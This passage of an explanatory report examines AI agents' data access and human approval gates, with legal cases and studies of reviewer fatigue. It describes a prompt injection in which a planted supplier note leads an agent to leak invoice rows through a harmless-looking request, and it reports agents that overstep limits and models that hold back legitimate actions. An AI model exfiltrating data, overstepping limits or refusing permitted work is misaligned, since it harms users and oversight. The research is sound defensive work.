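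If neither has seen the card, Ben does best to contradict Ann, which gives each of them an even chance of 6, or 3 on average. If Ann has peeked and Ben knows it, he copies her guess and each gets 2. If she has peeked and he doesn't know it, he contradicts her and she gets 6 every time.

| | Does not look | Looks, and the other side knows | Looks in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | A certain 50 | 100 or nothing, 50 on average | 75 on average |
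| Ann | 3 on average | 2 | 6 |

An agent's user can also benefit when others see what it reads. A supplier who knows that a buyer's agent has compared his prices with his rivals' may offer her a discount. The effect depends on what the other side can do with the knowledge, so a search that would be harmless in a laboratory may cost the user money in a negotiation.

### Personal data

The law may restrict an agent's reading even when it harms nobody. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation governs the processing of information about identifiable people, and processing includes retrieving or consulting that information. Opening a patient's record, which has a fairly high risk score in Anthropic's data, therefore counts as processing even if the agent changes nothing.

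An organisation that uses an agent this way needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent, and a definite purpose. It must not process more data than that purpose requires. Health data are subject to stricter rules, and personal information that is already public keeps some protection. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, but that exemption would not cover a laboratory.

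These requirements conflict with letting an agent read anything that might be useful. If the dead cells had come from human donors, an agent looking for what the cells had in common might have opened every donor's file. The laboratory could avoid this by giving the agent a login that shows the sample records but not the donors' details. The scientist's approval would not be enough, because she can't consent on the donors' behalf.

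### Amazon v. Perplexity

A customer may read her own account on a shopping site, but it is less clear whether she may send an agent to do it. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents off the site, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

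In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and to destroy the data the agents had obtained, according to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the law firm Jones Day's account of the companies' dispute. An appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

On 4 August, three appeal judges cancelled the order. Smith (2026) explained their reasons in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. Comet's agent sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user uses the agent as a tool to access Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity probably does not access them. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation of the law could expose ordinary users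 to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

The ruling applies only to these facts. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law, or if it controlled the agent more closely. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its customers accept.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

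Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse. Muse's users saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions Amazon's customers have agreed to.

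Both disputes are partly about whether an agent must identify itself as an agent. Perplexity chose not to have its agent send a line of text that would have identified it and let Amazon block it, and Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself either. An agent that doesn't identify itself may put its user in breach of the site's terms, even if it only looks up her own past orders.

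## Where should approval be required, and how well does it work?

Anyone building an agent that reads freely still has to decide which other steps need a person's approval. People stop reading the requests if the agent asks too often, but serious mistakes get through if it asks too rarely. Economists studied a similar choice long before AI agents existed.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examined projects that might damage the environment by an uncertain amount. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of a forest. Farmers who clear it this year can't have it back next year, but if they keep it, they can still clear it then. Keeping the forest has extra value if they may learn in the meantime how much it is worth. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*.

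Henry published much the same result in 1974. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) summarises it as saying that someone with an all-or-nothing choice should wait if the benefits are uncertain, the step is irreversible and she can learn more by waiting, even if she loses something by the delay. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) adds that she should go ahead once the loss from waiting exceeds the expected value of the information she would gain.

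Suppose an act gains 100 with a probability of 0.6 and loses 120 otherwise. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 on average. Someone who waits to learn whether the act will succeed acts only if it will, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average, or 48 more than acting now. If she can instead undo a failure so that it loses only 10 in total, acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, and waiting adds only 4.

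In both cases, the gain from waiting is the chance of failure multiplied by the loss it would cause. If the delay and attention for each approval request amount to a loss of 5, the agent should ask in the first case but not in the second, even though the act is equally likely to fail in both. This supports requiring approval for steps that are hard to undo, which were under 1% of the calls in Anthropic's sample. Builders can therefore avoid some requests by making steps easier to undo, for example by saving a copy of a file before the agent edits it.

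Waiting gains nothing if nobody learns anything in the meantime, as the OECD points out. An approval gate therefore helps only if the person knows or can find out something that the agent doesn't. The scientist with the dead cells knows that she promised the last March vial to a colleague. Someone looking at Yudkowsky's DNA sequence knows nothing useful about it, so asking her would only cause delay. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD's example is global warming, which continues while governments put off a decision. Similarly, a flask of sick cells may die before the scientist answers.

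### How carefully people check

The figure of 60 assumes that the approver always finds out the truth. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people fall far short of this. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests to carry out a single step but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and adding the testers' refusals would have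 raised the total to only 943.

In the example above, an approver who never refuses a good act raises the value of acting from 12 to 18.5 if they catch 13.6% of bad acts, and to 54.7 if they catch 89%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default instead of asking the user, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have approved commands they would have refused on their own computers. In real work, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen between the two, and careful users may have chosen differently from careless ones.

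People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. The approval requests were in plain language, and unrequested actions were common, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among routine ones.

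Commands are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents that work with files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a program called setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the program contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the agent acted without asking because the user had turned approval off. Some users do this to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

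### Fewer and larger approvals

People rejected 3% of single steps but 39% of plans, which suggests that they may read a few large requests more carefully than many small ones. That would suit research agents, since people often approve experiments in batches, as Robin's team did. But there are two other explanations for the difference.

People may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different method, and doing so takes little effort because the agent will write another. Most single steps, however, are harmless. If only 1% of them deserved refusal, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so the 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that anyone was careless.

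Harmlessness does not fully explain the approvals, because every tester saw a planted dangerous command and 86% approved it. Anthropic reports no matching experiment that hides a dangerous step in a plan and counts how many people notice. The idea that people read plans more carefully than commands is therefore plausible but untested.

Making requests rarer does not seem to be enough. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed 83% of dangerous commands. Another group in Yan's experiment first set rules for whether the agent could always take, had to ask before taking, or could never take each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group that had to approve everything. Setting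 the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone.

Reviewers of larger requests can also become less careful over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 programmers through 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) written by AI agents. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 27.9% in the programmers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Even the later rate is far below 97%, though a review containing only comments also counts as a non-approval.

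The agents' code may have improved over the seven months, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, a long time for an agent that can't continue without an answer.

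A different advantage of plans may be that they contain more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval requests that current products make. Plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, while single-line commands, the most common kind of request, give the least.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

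Sometimes the approval request itself contains nothing wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so she is likely to say yes.

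Approving a plan at the start would not have prevented this, because the agent departed from the plan only after reading the note. The same thing could happen to the scientist with the dead cells. Suppose she lets her agent complain to the serum supplier but tells it to keep her unpublished results private. The agent might copy those results into its notes while reading, and later ask to attach the notes to the complaint.

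Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval request helps. Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
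| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last screen would show that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The reviewer would still have to judge whether this breaks the user's rule.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the estimate is a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, arranging the facts made no difference, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Real reviewers will see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did,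 so they may be less alert.

The more informative screens took about twice as long to read as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, but five would take under three minutes. This time saving is a better reason to require fewer approvals than the hope that people will be more alert, because a scientist with only five decisions to make has time to see the evidence for each.

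Software can also stop some of these requests before they reach anyone. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files and data each new file came from and compares the result with the user's instructions. In their tests, one small language model carried out the unsafe action in 43.3% of runs without the monitor and in 5.0% when the monitor could block it. The number of legitimate runs it completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. These tests used prepared scenarios with complete records, but a laboratory's mixture of old databases and email may not provide such records.

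### Acting on part of the records

The scientist's decision also depends on what the agent found. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that may have seen only some of the relevant records. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but there are two reservations under that name. The researchers varied what the search returned and counted how often agents cancelled without asking which reservation the user meant.

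| What the search returned | 36 earlier models, average | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

The percentages cover 16 tasks of this kind. The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always opened the second record when the search result count included it. When nothing pointed to a second record, they went ahead almost every time, as a careful assistant might.

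Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postal code to a standard test of customer service agents. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models in this part of the study did so in about a fifth.

An approval gate might not prevent such mistakes. If a laboratory has two vials with the same label and its database returns only the first, the agent will ask to thaw "the March vial", and the scientist will approve without knowing that the request refers to somebody else's cells.

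Listing every match made agents less likely to change the wrong account or reveal the other customer's details, but they still revealed those details in about a third of conversations. The best solution was a search that asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. Agents then completed about as many tasks as when there was only one customer, and never changed the wrong account. However, the simulated customers always knew their street and told the truth. A real system would also have to check who was asking.

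Being able to undo a step didn't solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier models a way to restore what they had changed, some became more willing to act. But nearly all of those that acted after seeing a count of two told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs, and being able to undo a mistake easily is little help if nobody learns of it.

### Whether models know when to ask

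If an agent could tell which steps needed approval, its developers would not have to decide in advance. Serdar and Mertayak (2026) tested this in *SteerBench-Work* with 106 descriptions of a moment just before a workplace action. Each includes the available evidence, and the model must say whether the action should go ahead or wait for a person. Across 30 combinations of models and settings, models held back 28.1% of the actions that should have gone ahead and allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones.

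Models seemed to react to familiar dangers even after somebody had dealt with them. They were right 98.5% of the time in scenarios based on well-known incidents, such as a government's unlawful debt notices to benefit recipients, but only 63.8% of the time in similar scenarios where signed evidence had already cleared the action. No model approved a credit limit increase that had passed all its fairness checks. The gap depends partly on who decides the right answer. It shrank from about 35 points to 4 when judged by the majority opinion of three other people, although models still held back far too many legitimate actions.

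This seems to contradict the tests in which agents acted too readily. Serdar and Mertayak cite one such study, of coding agents given vague instructions, in which 56 to 68% of runs overstepped at least one limit. The results probably differ because SteerBench-Work points out the decision and asks the model for nothing else, while an agent in the middle of a task first has to notice that there is a decision to make. Serdar and Mertayak tested only models available by early June 2026, and newer ones may do better.

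It is therefore safer to let software identify the steps that might need approval, and to use a model only to judge those steps. Suppose 100 such steps include two unsafe ones. A model with the error rates in SteerBench-Work would send a person about 28 of the safe steps for approval, and almost certainly both of the unsafe ones. The person would review about 30 requests instead of 100, and one in 15 would be unsafe instead of one in 50.

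### People or automated checks

One argument for replacing human approval with automated checks is that people tire of reviewing requests and automated checks don't. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with approval requests switched off, so for many users the alternative to an automated check is no check at all. Software professionals interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. In the mathematical model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), each request makes the reviewer less attentive, so asking about every action is less safe than asking about some of them.

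A third group in Yan's experiment had an automated reviewer that let eight of the 18 actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46% of the seven. These approvals were not necessarily mistakes, because an action that nobody requested may still be welcome. For example, someone who hadn't thought of travel insurance may be glad to pay $12 for it when the assistant suggests it. The reviewer can detect that she didn't request the insurance, but it has to ask her to find out whether she wants it.

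This is a reason to keep human approval for decisions that depend on a person's wishes or responsibilities. Feng and colleagues recommend giving agents little autonomy in high-stakes expert work, where mistakes have serious consequences and someone may be legally accountable. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The evidence of fatigue also comes mostly from programming, where an agent may ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon. An agent that proposes laboratory experiments might ask twice a week. The physicians who reviewed AMIE's interviews often edited its work, so they were evidently reading it.

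The two kinds of check can work together. In the cell run, software could confirm that the proposed experiment stays within the budget and that the database lists only one matching vial. These software checks would not reveal the promise to the colleague, because the scientist made it in conversation and never wrote it down.
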